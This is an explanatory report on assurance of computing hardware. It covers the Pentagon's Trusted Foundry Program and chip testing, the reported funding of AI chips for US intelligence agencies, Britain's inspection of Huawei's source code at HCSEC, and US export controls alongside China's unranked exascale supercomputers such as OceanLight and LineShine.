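Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy on trusted chips in 2003, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). In 2004 the Pentagon and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry Program. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other organisations' designs. A new NSA office managed a contract with IBM that gave the whole government access to the company's foundry. IBM was the only American-owned company that could make the most advanced chips the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies needed.

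The Pentagon judged the people and processes behind a chip more than the chip itself. Engineers design the circuit, a specialist firm makes the masks (the stencils used to print it), the foundry prints it on silicon, and other firms package and test the chip. Someone could tamper with the chip or steal the design at any of these steps. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, therefore accredited companies for each step. These companies needed clearances for their premises and staff.

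From 2006 the programme also included companies that made older kinds of chip. It had 64 accredited suppliers by August 2014 and 72 by the time of the hearing. The Pentagon required its programmes to use these suppliers for chips custom-designed for military use. But the military also bought many ordinary commercial chips, which the rule did not cover. Hamilton said the Navy bought "racks and racks" of circuit boards for its systems.

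### The sale to GlobalFoundries

In October 2014 IBM announced it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund. The sale went through in July 2015, after the US government's foreign investment committee approved it. IBM had recently begun a second ten-year arrangement with the Pentagon, which the government renewed one year at a time, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies.

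GAO, Congress's auditor, had already examined the programme at the House committee's request. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015) presented its findings. The Pentagon had tried to prevent malicious circuits and protect secret designs, but had not dealt with the risk of depending on one company. Other accredited suppliers got little business because they could not make the same chips. In February 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had urged the department to plan ahead "before each individual supply source becomes an emergency". Ten years later GAO found no near-term alternative to IBM's factories. Pentagon officials estimated that losing access to them would cost the department more than $1 billion.

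The Pentagon had a reasonable defence, because no military budget for chips could have reversed the decline in leading-edge foundries. One official said that their number had fallen from about ten to about four in a decade, and another said that updating a factory cost $5 billion to $10 billion. But the department could have started redesigning equipment or developing other sources years earlier, which Mak told the committee would have spread the cost.

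GAO's full April 2015 report was unclassified but restricted to official use. The public got a five-page statement that mentioned the possibility of a government-owned factory but omitted GAO's analysis of it. Outside engineers could not check GAO's reasons for ruling out each of the near-term alternatives.

GlobalFoundries obtained the necessary accreditation and went on supplying the military without the feared interruption. In September 2023 it announced a new ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion, though the first order was for only $17.3 million (GlobalFoundries, 2023). The company's *From Fab to the Field* lists two accredited plants, in New York and Vermont.

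But the military did fall behind the leading edge. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its next generation of chips, known as 7-nanometre. That left no accredited foundry for the most advanced designs, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program*. A government and industry working group had warned the year before that such a gap could cause a crisis.

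### Testing the chip instead of the factory

If no trusted factory can make a chip, the military can buy it elsewhere and check it. In 2014, before IBM's sale was complete, the Pentagon linked the testing laboratories of the Army, Navy, Air Force and NSA in a Joint Federated Assurance Center. Its research agencies were also looking for better ways to check chips. Officials later promoted this approach as "zero trust".

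A laboratory can open a chip, strip its layers one at a time, photograph the circuits and compare them with the original design. This is much quicker if the laboratory has the design files, so Hamilton wanted contracts to require suppliers to hand them over. Manufacturers of commercial chips keep the files, so laboratories depend on their cooperation.

The inspection destroys the chip, so the laboratory can test only a sample and must infer the condition of the rest of the batch. If a saboteur changed the masks, every chip printed from them has the same fault, and one specimen may reveal it. If someone swapped one chip in a hundred after manufacture, inspectors would have to take apart about 300 to have a 95% chance of including a swapped one. A military programme might not order many more chips than that.

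Testing a chip by running it leaves the chip intact but can easily miss a kill switch. If the switch responds only to one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need 585 years to try all of the roughly 1.8 × 10^19 possibilities. DES users relied on the same difficulty of trying every possibility to protect their keys.

Tracking is meant to catch substituted chips. In 2015, researchers were developing built-in sensors to identify a chip and record any tampering. They were also working on ways to split a design between factories, so that no single factory would see all of it, and to move production between foundries. These methods address theft and loss of supply, which testing alone cannot.

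Supporters of the newer approach can point out that accreditation also has limits. The Pentagon learns from it that a company has vetted staff and sound procedures, but a cleared employee can still sabotage a chip. Testing also works on chips from any factory, including advanced chips that accredited foundries cannot make.

Sceptics doubt that testing can give equal assurance, and Hamilton, whose job was to run such tests, gave them their best argument. He told the committee that the military uses hundreds of thousands of kinds of electronic parts and that "we can't really test our way out of this problem". He wanted laboratories to use threat intelligence to choose which parts to examine.

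The sceptics are probably right about custom chips for missiles or cipher machines. A controlled factory gives a saboteur fewer opportunities, and the laboratory can still test the finished chips. But most commercial chips have never been made in a trusted factory, so even occasional testing is an improvement for them.

### Intel's Secure Enclave

The government has also gone back to paying for a trusted factory. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to help companies build and modernise chip plants in the United States, according to GAO. In September 2024 Intel announced that it would receive up to $3 billion under the Act for Secure Enclave, a programme to expand trusted manufacturing of leading-edge chips for the government. The public learned the programme's general purpose and its maximum cost, but not which chips Intel would make or how many.

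In August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel said $3.2 billion of this was Secure Enclave money and the other $5.7 billion was CHIPS Act grants it had not yet received. Intel still had to deliver the secure chips.

The shareholding gives the government a stronger interest in keeping its supplier in business than it had with IBM. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the officials who judge whether Intel's work is good enough now serve a major shareholder. The government announced this stake, whereas the CIA hid its ownership of Crypto AG. But the same money now counts as both a secure manufacturing award and an investment in shares, so it is hard to tell from the published figure what the secure production costs.

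### AI chips for the intelligence agencies

The graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run large AI models come from a different supply chain. NVIDIA designs most of the GPUs American companies use, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of NVIDIA's. GPUs are commercial products, so an agency that buys them has no secret design to protect. It still has to worry about tampering and compete for supply with the world's largest technology companies.

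In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the government had secretly asked Congress for $9 billion to buy AI chips and data centres for intelligence agencies. It also reported that $800 million had come through reprogramming, in which officials move money that Congress approved for something else.

An agency with that much money cannot simply rent space in a commercial data centre, because a classified network has to be physically separate, and commercial centres connect their computers to the internet and serve many customers at once. The government must approve the building, the operator needs cleared staff, and security officers have to control what equipment goes in and out. Converting an existing centre means moving its customers and rebuilding much of its network, and a new one needs a site and a large supply of electricity.

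Some companies are building for this market. According to *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026), Amazon Web Services (AWS) and NVIDIA plan to install 100,000 GPUs for American government work at IL6 and above. These are part of an expansion that will add two million GPUs to AWS's data centres worldwide in 2027 and 2028.

### Did Congress approve the money?

It is not publicly known whether Congress has approved the $9 billion. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon openly requested $29.5 billion for fiscal year 2027 to buy AI supercomputers and build secure data centres. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* gives a figure of $46 billion for "government-owned" AI infrastructure. The two sums probably overlap, since a Pentagon official used the same phrase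 for the smaller one. Neither report says whether either sum includes the intelligence agencies' $9 billion.

The administration wanted the $46 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. That now looks unlikely. Defense Daily quoted Senator Mitch McConnell, who leads the Senate's defence spending panel, as saying it was "safe to conclude" there would be no third reconciliation bill. Senators proposed to move nearly $69 billion of the administration's requests into the ordinary defence bill, but the main items MeriTalk describes are missile defence, drones and munitions. The House Appropriations Committee had approved its own version of that bill, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's version, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026),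 was still a draft.

Even a finished bill might not settle the matter, because Congress could put the money in a classified annex or under another name in the public budget. The Senate's draft would add $2.1 billion to a budget for rocket launches as a "classified adjustment", according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

The published intelligence totals are weak evidence of which budget request included the $9 billion. The national programme, which pays for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies, requested $81.9 billion for 2026 and $82 billion for 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. An extra $9 billion would fit into the 2027 figure only if the agencies had cut almost as much elsewhere. The separate military programme has more room, because its request rose from $33.6 billion to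 $50 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. However, the Pentagon classifies everything except the total. The $9 billion may also have been a separate request that appears in neither total.

### Estimating a state's AI capacity

Researchers who want to know how much AI a government can run usually start with its compute, the number and type of chips it can use. For American classified work, they have only fragments to go on:

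| | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Eight firms with agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, including NVIDIA and AWS | What hardware each supplies to which agency |
| Money | Budget totals, the Pentagon's AI requests and the reported $9 billion | How much goes on chips, and how much on buildings and power |
| Quantities | The 100,000 GPUs planned by AWS and NVIDIA | How many are installed, and what the agencies already own |
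| Sites | Some proposals for data centres on military bases | Which centres handle secret work, and their capacity |
| Workloads | General descriptions such as "national security workloads" | Which models run, for whom and how often |

The list of companies comes from the War Department, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department's announcement gives no sums, quantities or sites. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that the House defence bill would require scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases, so more information about sites may follow.

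If an installed GPU costs between $40,000 and $80,000, including its share of the building, cooling and network, the $9 billion would pay for between 112,500 and 225,000 GPUs. The estimate also depends on when the agencies spend the money. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defence funds, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Even an exact count would leave the computing power uncertain, because a newer chip does more work than an older one.

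Knowing how much computing power there is would still not reveal its use. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs could train a new model or run a company's existing model to answer questions from thousands of analysts. A rival government that assumes the worst may build more than it needs, while a legislator who relies on the published contracts may underestimate how much there is to oversee. Researchers can also double-count chips if they add the AWS plan to the $9 billion, because the agencies might spend part of that money on renting AWS's GPUs.

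## The British centre that inspected Huawei's equipment

A laboratory that tests commercial chips for the Pentagon can see a chip's design only if the manufacturer agrees. Huawei, a Chinese company that makes equipment for phone and broadband networks, gave Britain much more access. From 2010, inspectors with British security clearances read Huawei's source code, the instructions its programmers write, at a centre that Huawei owned and paid for. From 2015, an oversight board published yearly reports on their work.

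### Huawei's money and the government's clearances

BT, Britain's former state phone company, gave Huawei a large contract in the mid-2000s. In 2010 Huawei and the government agreed on how to provide reasonable assurance that the company's growing role in British networks did not threaten national security. That November Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

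Huawei did not want rivals to see its code, and the government did not want attackers to learn about unrepaired faults in British networks. When the centre moved in 2018, government security teams and Huawei's head office both had to approve the new building.

Permanent staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the British intelligence services must hold. The vetting usually took about six months, during which colleagues escorted new recruits. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave. The centre had 38 staff by the end of 2018. It aimed to examine every relevant Huawei product in Britain at least once every two years.

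In June 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised the centre as "self-policing" and said that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, should employ its staff, as reported in Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"*. The committee also asked why the centre was only then approaching full operation, more than seven years after the BT contract. The UK Government (2013) reproduced this complaint in its reply.

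At a minimum, the committee wanted GCHQ to supervise the centre more closely and the government to help choose its staff. The government's response was much closer to this than to a GCHQ takeover. After the UK National Security Adviser's review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the government set up the oversight board in early 2014 and had GCHQ lead the appointment of senior staff. Huawei still employed everyone at the centre, according to Engadget's *UK report concludes Huawei's no threat to national security* (2015).

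The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, came to chair the board. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members included two more Huawei managers, the centre's director, civil servants, and representatives of BT and Vodafone. GCHQ could settle any disagreement, but the members agreed each report from 2018 to 2021 unanimously. Huawei's executives therefore endorsed some very harsh findings about their own company. The board also decided that those reports needed no confidential annex, so the public received its full assessment.

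### Matching the code to the network

Reading the source code was not enough, because phone networks run binaries, which are files of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. Binaries are much harder for people to read. If Huawei, or an intruder in its computers, compiled something other than the code in Banbury, the inspectors would have approved the wrong software. The Clipper panel's review had left a similar gap.

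The inspectors' solution was to establish binary equivalence. They take Huawei's source code, recreate the computers, compilers and settings that Huawei used, and compile the code themselves. They compare the result with the version Huawei released to customers, and that version with the software installed in British networks. The files may differ, because a compiler may insert details such as the date, but the inspectors must explain every difference. If they can, they know that the source code they read is the code used to build the installed software, though it may still have many faults.

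The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the code for features that British phone companies had bought. Huawei did not promise the full code and build environments until December 2016, and finished sending the missing code in autumn 2017. All the new packages contained more code than the old ones.

For most of its first seven years, the centre worked from incomplete material. During that time, the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) and again in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". The 2017 verdict is especially hard to defend, because the board already knew about the missing code and the failed rebuilds.

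Access to the full code also revealed that Huawei could not reliably rebuild its own products. In 2017, engineers examined four products from different parts of the company and found that none had a repeatable build. Some compilers were so old that they could produce different output from the same code. The build computers still held leftovers from earlier jobs, and components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. As a result, a mismatch between builds was not evidence of tampering, and a saboteur's change could easily go unnoticed among the innocent differences.

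After much work, the engineers got one of the four products, a piece of broadband equipment, to build consistently. No British phone company could install that version, because it depended on other software that their networks lacked. At the end of 2018, checks on the other three products were still unfinished. The inspectors and the NCSC decided that Huawei would do better to redesign its whole build process.

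| Report | Products evaluated in the previous year | Progress on rebuilding | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | One product builds consistently | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | Checks on the other three pilot products unfinished | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2020 | 42 | Eight builds verified | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2021 | 24, during the pandemic | Eight builds met the standard during the year | No overall improvement in software quality |

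The eight builds reported in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) were an advance, but Huawei had produced them through a special project for Britain. The NCSC wanted the company's normal process to produce matching builds, and doubted that the improvement would last. Huawei was also supplying five versions of its 5G base station to four British phone companies, so the inspectors had to analyse separate code for each customer.

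### What the inspectors found in the code

The most detailed findings are in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), by the American law firm Skadden, described it as the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's security by any national government.

The inspectors compared two versions of the software in Huawei's 4G base station. They looked in particular for copies of OpenSSL, a widely used component that encrypts network connections. When someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, a manufacturer has to repair every copy it has used. The older version contained 70 full copies from four different releases of OpenSSL, and 304 partial copies from 14 releases. Huawei had cut these to six full and 17 partial copies in the newer version, but that version still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some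 dating back to 2006.

An incident in Shanghai in June 2018 shows why the inspectors did not rely on paperwork. Huawei presented its procedure for managing such components, with some evidence that its staff followed it. The NCSC then picked one of them, OpenSSL, as a test case and asked for searches of the live development database. The searches found an unmanageable number of permitted versions, including some that were no longer supported.

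The inspectors also looked at how the base station handled memory. Some standard functions for copying data do not check that it will fit in the space available, and an attacker may be able to exploit them to overwrite neighbouring data and take control. Huawei's own rules prohibited these functions, but on one circuit board that dealt with traffic from outside, the inspectors counted roughly 1,200 calls to them, about one in eight of all calls to data-copying functions.

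Some of the code redefined a function with a safe name so that it called an unsafe one. A reviewer who searched the source for prohibited names could easily miss this. The board wrote that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

Another problem was an old operating system that Huawei had bought from an outside supplier. All its programs shared one area of memory, so a flaw in any of them could expose the rest. In September 2017 the NCSC noticed that the supplier's normal support would end in 2020, while many of the products had to stay in service longer. Huawei and the phone companies took 18 months to begin replacing the operating system. By the end of 2020 they had dealt with 52% of the affected circuit boards, another 23% had reached the end of their supported life, and the remaining quarter still needed work.

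The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the phone companies in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the rise to better inspection and a few badly written components, not to a further decline in Huawei's work. One set of flaws in 2019 affected broadband equipment, in code that was accessible through customers' connections. Huawei fixed them on time but added a command that switched off other protective checks.

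The board's verdict of "limited assurance" meant that the board could not be confident of managing the risks over the long term, but it said that British networks were no more vulnerable than the year before. The board could give even limited assurance only because the inspectors knew the installed equipment so well, and they would have to build up that knowledge again for new products.

### Bad engineering or interference?

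The board reported in both 2019 and 2020 that the NCSC "does not believe that the defects identified are a result of Chinese state interference". The NCSC blamed basic engineering failures for the defects, which many kinds of attacker could exploit. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the 2019 flaws in Britain.

This reading of the evidence is plausible because the faults were numerous, often elementary and spread across many products, and a government that wanted a secret way in would probably prefer one that other attackers could not find. But the statement covers only the defects that the inspectors found, so it does not rule out a hidden weakness elsewhere, particularly in products whose running software they could not match to the source code.

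Bad code can also hide deliberate sabotage, because an inspector who has already found many careless mistakes in a program has little reason to suspect that the next one was made on purpose. Crypto AG's owners had counted on much the same disguise.

### Could Huawei's employees inspect Huawei?

The published findings suggest that the inspectors did not go easy on Huawei, even though it paid their salaries. They normally reported vulnerabilities to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. In 2019, however, they delayed giving Huawei the full details of a vulnerability of national significance so that British networks could protect themselves first.

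Every year the board had the accounting firm Ernst & Young audit the inspectors' independence. The auditors held the same clearance as the inspectors, and the government paid for the audit. It covered the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, choice of work, reporting, and cooperation from the rest of Huawei. The auditors found some smaller problems but never a major one.

In the 2019 audit year, five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests were met late, and one of the delays held up a review. The next year, six of nine hardware requests were met late, but the board was satisfied that this had not affected the centre's work. The auditors also found that three reports had reached Huawei before the NCSC or the phone companies saw them. All three concerned low-impact issues, and the centre changed its system to prevent a repeat.

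The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) states that a letter from Huawei gave the centre's director authority over money and staff. The letter expired on 20 December 2020, and the company was late in issuing another. Nothing seems to have gone wrong, but the inspectors' formal independence depended on a document that the inspected company had to renew. In the same year, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board objected that no contract or negotiation should limit that choice.

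Huawei's ownership of the centre probably affected what the inspectors had to work with more than what they were willing to write. The company decided how much code to send in the early years and how quickly to ship equipment. It could also reject unwelcome conclusions, as it did in 2016 when the centre described many of the faults in its build process. Later work showed that those findings were correct and applied across the company. Making the inspectors GCHQ employees, as the parliamentary committee had wanted, would not by itself have solved these problems.

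The board also agreed that Ernst & Young's audit would not judge the technical work, the security of the centre's computers, or whether the arrangement was a good idea. The NCSC assessed the technical work and repeatedly endorsed the arrangement as the best way to manage the risk. But it had helped to run the arrangement from the start, so it was partly assessing its own work.

### American sanctions and the removal from 5G

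The harsh report of March 2019 did not lead Britain to ban Huawei. In January 2020 the government announced that phone companies could keep using suppliers it considered riskier, subject to restrictions. For Huawei, the restrictions included the centre's continued work.

The government changed its decision on 14 July 2020, after the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei's supply of chips. Huawei had already begun replacing American parts, and the inspectors had found that they would need much more hardware analysis to be as confident in the new products. The NCSC now feared that it and the centre could not provide enough assurance for some of these products. It advised phone companies to stop buying them, and the government announced that Huawei equipment would have to leave British 5G networks by the end of 2027.

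The sanctions were therefore the immediate cause, but they mattered partly because they made Huawei's equipment harder to inspect. The earlier findings must have made the NCSC less willing to take unfamiliar products on trust. The oversight board had no input into the 2020 decisions.

The sanctions also affected the centre, which had trouble obtaining some testing tools because it was part of Huawei's British subsidiary and therefore on the American Entity List too. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move it into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly but which was not on the list.

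In October 2022 the government made the 5G deadline legally binding. Phone companies now have a little over a year to meet it, and can keep using installed equipment until then. TechRadar's *UK experts criticise Huawei progress on addressing security issues* noted that Huawei's customers also included broadband providers. The NCSC expected the centre to remain essential for as long as Huawei equipment stayed in British networks.

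The inspectors in Banbury were still at work in this period, but the public has had much less information about it. The last published report covers 2020. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported, citing the Telegraph, that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, had decided to shelve publication. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reported that the department responsible would not comment and that it was unclear whether the board was still writing reports.

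### Did inspection make the equipment safer?

The NCSC saw the discovery of so many faults as evidence of "the model working properly". Without the centre, phone companies would have run the same software and known less about it. The inspectors' reports helped the companies protect their networks, and Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020. The NCSC also knew the installed equipment well enough to dictate repairs in an emergency.

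Critics can answer that inspection never made Huawei a reliable supplier for Britain. The government's security experts first demanded proper control of Huawei's code and build tools in 2010, and the inspectors were still finding serious failures in 2018. Some flaws they reported in one version of a product reappeared in the next. When Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, the NCSC saw no credible plan for the money, and the board recalled that similar promises since 2012 had achieved little.

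Both sides are partly right, because the centre had more than one job. It was very good at finding out how competent Huawei was, and fairly good at getting particular faults repaired. It could not make the company change how it worked. Nor could it establish that Huawei was acting in good faith, since a few dozen people cannot prove that a huge and constantly changing codebase contains no hidden weakness. The NCSC's approach had assumed that Huawei's engineering would meet normal industry standards and that inspection would be an extra check. The engineering fell short of those standards, so the inspectors spent much of their time on quality control that Huawei should have done itself.

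It is also hard to know how much worse Huawei was than Ericsson or Nokia, the main alternatives for 5G, because the centre inspected only Huawei. A phone company that replaces its Huawei equipment no longer has to worry about a Chinese supplier, but it may be installing software that no government inspector has examined as closely.

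## Export controls and China's undisclosed supercomputers

The American sanctions that cost Huawei its place in British 5G networks were part of a longer effort to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese military. Supercomputers were an early target because a country that no longer sets off nuclear test explosions can use them to simulate the explosions. The same computer can forecast the weather or help design an airliner, so its existence proves little about its purpose. British inspectors could read Huawei's code, but American export officials had to judge Chinese computing centres from a distance, and from about 2019 China published much less about them.

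### From Tianhe-2 to the seven listings

China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built Tianhe-2, which became the world's fastest publicly ranked computer in 2013. It ran on Intel processors, and NUDT wanted more for an upgrade. Intel applied for an export licence, but the US Commerce Department refused it. The refusal became public in April 2015, two months after the department had put NUDT on its Entity List. The department wrote in the Federal Register (2015), the US government's official journal of rules, that it believed Tianhe-2 and the older Tianhe-1A were used in "nuclear explosive activities".

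NUDT replaced Intel's accelerators with its own and nearly doubled the machine's peak speed by 2018. By then another Chinese computer, Sunway TaihuLight, had taken first place with processors designed in China. TaihuLight's engineers had been developing their own chips for about a decade, so the 2015 refusal cannot be why they started, but it must have made the work seem more urgent.

In June 2019 the US Commerce Department added more Chinese supercomputer developers to the Entity List, including Sugon, a computer maker, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. It named them, with the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), as the leaders of China's effort to build the next generation of supercomputers. The department explained in the Federal Register notice *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) that Sugon had publicly acknowledged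 military customers, an army research institute owned Jiangnan, and NUDT had kept buying controlled goods under another name.

In April 2021 the United States added seven more organisations to its Entity List. The Federal Register's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) names the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip organisations, including Phytium, whose processors NUDT used. Officials would review licence applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that they would normally refuse them. According to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Blacklists Seven Chinese Supercomputing Firms* (2021), the official grounds were work on supercomputers for military users, military modernisation or weapons of mass destruction. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in a US Department of Commerce statement (2021) that perhaps almost all modern weapons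 depend on such computers.

The department needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation threatens American interests, and it seldom publishes the intelligence behind that belief. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much of a national centre's computing time was used for weapons work. It was reasonable to suspect that some was, since NUDT is a military university and the United States uses its own fastest government computer, El Capitan, to maintain its nuclear stockpile.

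### Missing from the ranking

The TOP500 project has ranked supercomputers since 1993. To enter, an operator submits the result of a test called Linpack, which solves a very large set of simultaneous equations using 64-bit numbers. Solving *n* equations takes about two-thirds of *n*³ operations, and the computer's speed is that number divided by the running time. The Chinese computer that leads the ranking today solved about 37.6 million equations, which takes 3.6 × 10^22 operations. At its reported speed of 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10^18 operations a second), the run must have lasted about four and a half hours.

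China used to be open about its plans. In November 2018, Depei Qian, the chief scientist of its national supercomputing project, described three prototypes for exascale computers, machines that reach at least one exaflop, in a 45-minute talk at an American conference (Feldman, 2018, *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes*).

Sources disagree about when China withdrew from the Linpack ranking. insideHPC (2025) dates the withdrawal to 2017, Jon Peddie Research (2026) to 2019, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* to about 2021, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) to 2023. They are probably describing different machines. Ordinary Chinese systems stayed in the ranking for years, and Data Center Dynamics counted 134 in 2023. For the fastest systems, 2019 is the best date. According to an HPCwire report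 relayed by Data Center Dynamics, someone provisionally submitted two Chinese systems that year, at about 260 and 315 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), and withdrew them before publication. Either would have easily beaten the leader, an American machine at 148.6 petaflops.

The seven listings of April 2021 came too late to have started the silence, but those of 2015 and 2019 could have. A contact at a Chinese facility told The Next Platform, a trade news site, that exascale test results had come in during March 2021, just before the April listings. The contact was unhappy that so much engineering would go unrecognised abroad.

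### What the scientists published

The engineers got some recognition anyway, because other scientists wanted to publish results from the new computers. In 2019 Google claimed that its quantum chip Sycamore needed 200 seconds for a task that would take a conventional supercomputer 10,000 years. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in response, in *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*, that a "new Sunway supercomputer" could do it in 304 seconds. Several of them worked at the Wuxi centre, which the United States had added to its export-control list that April.

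To make their result credible, the researchers had to describe the computer, which outsiders call OceanLight. Their largest run used 107,520 processors with 390 cores each, or 41,932,800 cores. Each processor has six groups of cores, and each pair of groups can do 4.7 trillion operations a second, so one processor can do 14.1 trillion and all 107,520 can reach about 1.5 exaflops. *New Sunway*, a technical summary, lists 13.8 to 14.03 trillion 64-bit operations a second per processor, which gives nearly the same total. A second paper, *Redefining the Quantum Supremacy Baseline With a New Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (2021), also reported full-scale runs on the machine.

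That is a theoretical peak. Liu and colleagues sustained 1.2 exaflops, but with 32-bit numbers, so their figure is not a Linpack score. David Kahaner, who runs a programme that follows Asian technology, put OceanLight's peak at 1.3 exaflops and its sustained speed at 1.05. His peak is lower than the 1.5 exaflops the paper implies, perhaps because the test used fewer processors or ran them more slowly. His sustained figure is still believable, because TaihuLight achieved 74% of its peak on Linpack, and 74% of 1.5 exaflops is 1.1.

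The evidence for the second machine, Tianhe-3, is weaker. Kahaner gave its speed as 1.7 exaflops peak and 1.3 sustained, and said that someone had told him the Linpack result two days earlier. HPCwire found several sources who confirmed the core of his account, but they may all have heard it from the same people. The processors are also uncertain. Kahaner described Phytium chips paired with a separate accelerator. Tom's Hardware later described a system called Tianhe Xingyi, which seemed to be the same computer but reportedly used another chip, the MT3000.

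Visits to China gave outsiders a little more information. In 2022, the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500* quoted Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who co-founded the TOP500, as saying that the two machines' performance "remains a mystery" because nobody had submitted results. A year later, he attended a workshop in Beijing and thought China might have three exascale computers running, Ling reported in the same newspaper. Visitors hear what their hosts choose to mention, so his account is useful evidence about whether the machines exist but poor evidence of their speed.

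| Computer | Main public evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | Scientific papers that count its processors | Very likely exascale at peak; probably exascale on Linpack |
| Tianhe-3 | Kahaner's sources and later press reports | Very likely exists; speed and chips uncertain |
| Sugon's planned machine | Talks about a prototype and plans | No good public evidence that the full machine ran |
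| LineShine | Submitted Linpack result and technical report | Speed well established; chip's manufacturer unknown |

None of this shows what the computers were for. A centre that publishes quantum simulations can also run warhead calculations. China's own ranking of its top 100 systems also omitted the exascale machines, so Chinese readers learned no more about them than foreigners did.

### LineShine

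In June 2026, LineShine debuted at the top of the TOP500 ranking. The computer is at the Shenzhen centre, one of the seven organisations listed in 2021. It reached 2.198 exaflops, compared with El Capitan's 1.809, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted LineShine among only five publicly verified exascale computers.

Dongarra visited LineShine, and *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives enough detail to check the official figures against one another, which nobody could do for Tianhe-3. Each of LineShine's 22,680 nodes has 608 cores, for a total of 13,789,440, exactly the number in the ranking. Each node can do 120.6 trillion 64-bit operations a second, for a total of 2.735 exaflops, almost exactly the stated peak.

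He could not report who made the LX2 processor or what production process they used. Jon Peddie Research attributed the design to Huawei, but nobody has confirmed that or identified the factory. The chip's origin is the most important fact about the machine for American officials who want to know whether their controls on chipmaking work.

Dongarra said that LineShine's builders saw no bar to submitting a result because they had used no state money, according to Soha's *Siêu máy tính Trung Quốc LineShine vượt Mỹ*, a Vietnamese news report. Chinese researchers had been telling him for years that they were not allowed to submit. These accounts suggest that a policy kept state projects from submitting results, though no such order is public. That policy may still be in force, because TOP500 (2026) reported no other big new Chinese system in its November list.

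Absence from the ranking is weak evidence of military secrecy by itself, because large American technology companies mostly stay out of it too. Reuters cited a study by Pilz and colleagues, which found that Colossus, the AI computer owned by Elon Musk's xAI, was probably already more powerful than El Capitan in 2025.

### Testing the machine, the buyer and the chip

The Entity List identifies restricted buyers by name, so a buyer that can use another name may evade it. In October 2022 the Commerce Department added controls that do not depend on the customer's name.

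Under one export control, a supplier needs a licence to send many kinds of chip and computer to China if it knows that they will go into a supercomputer. The rules define a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square and three metres high. NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, can reach about 0.067 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, so about 1,500 of them in one such hall would qualify. LineShine's peak is 27 times the threshold.

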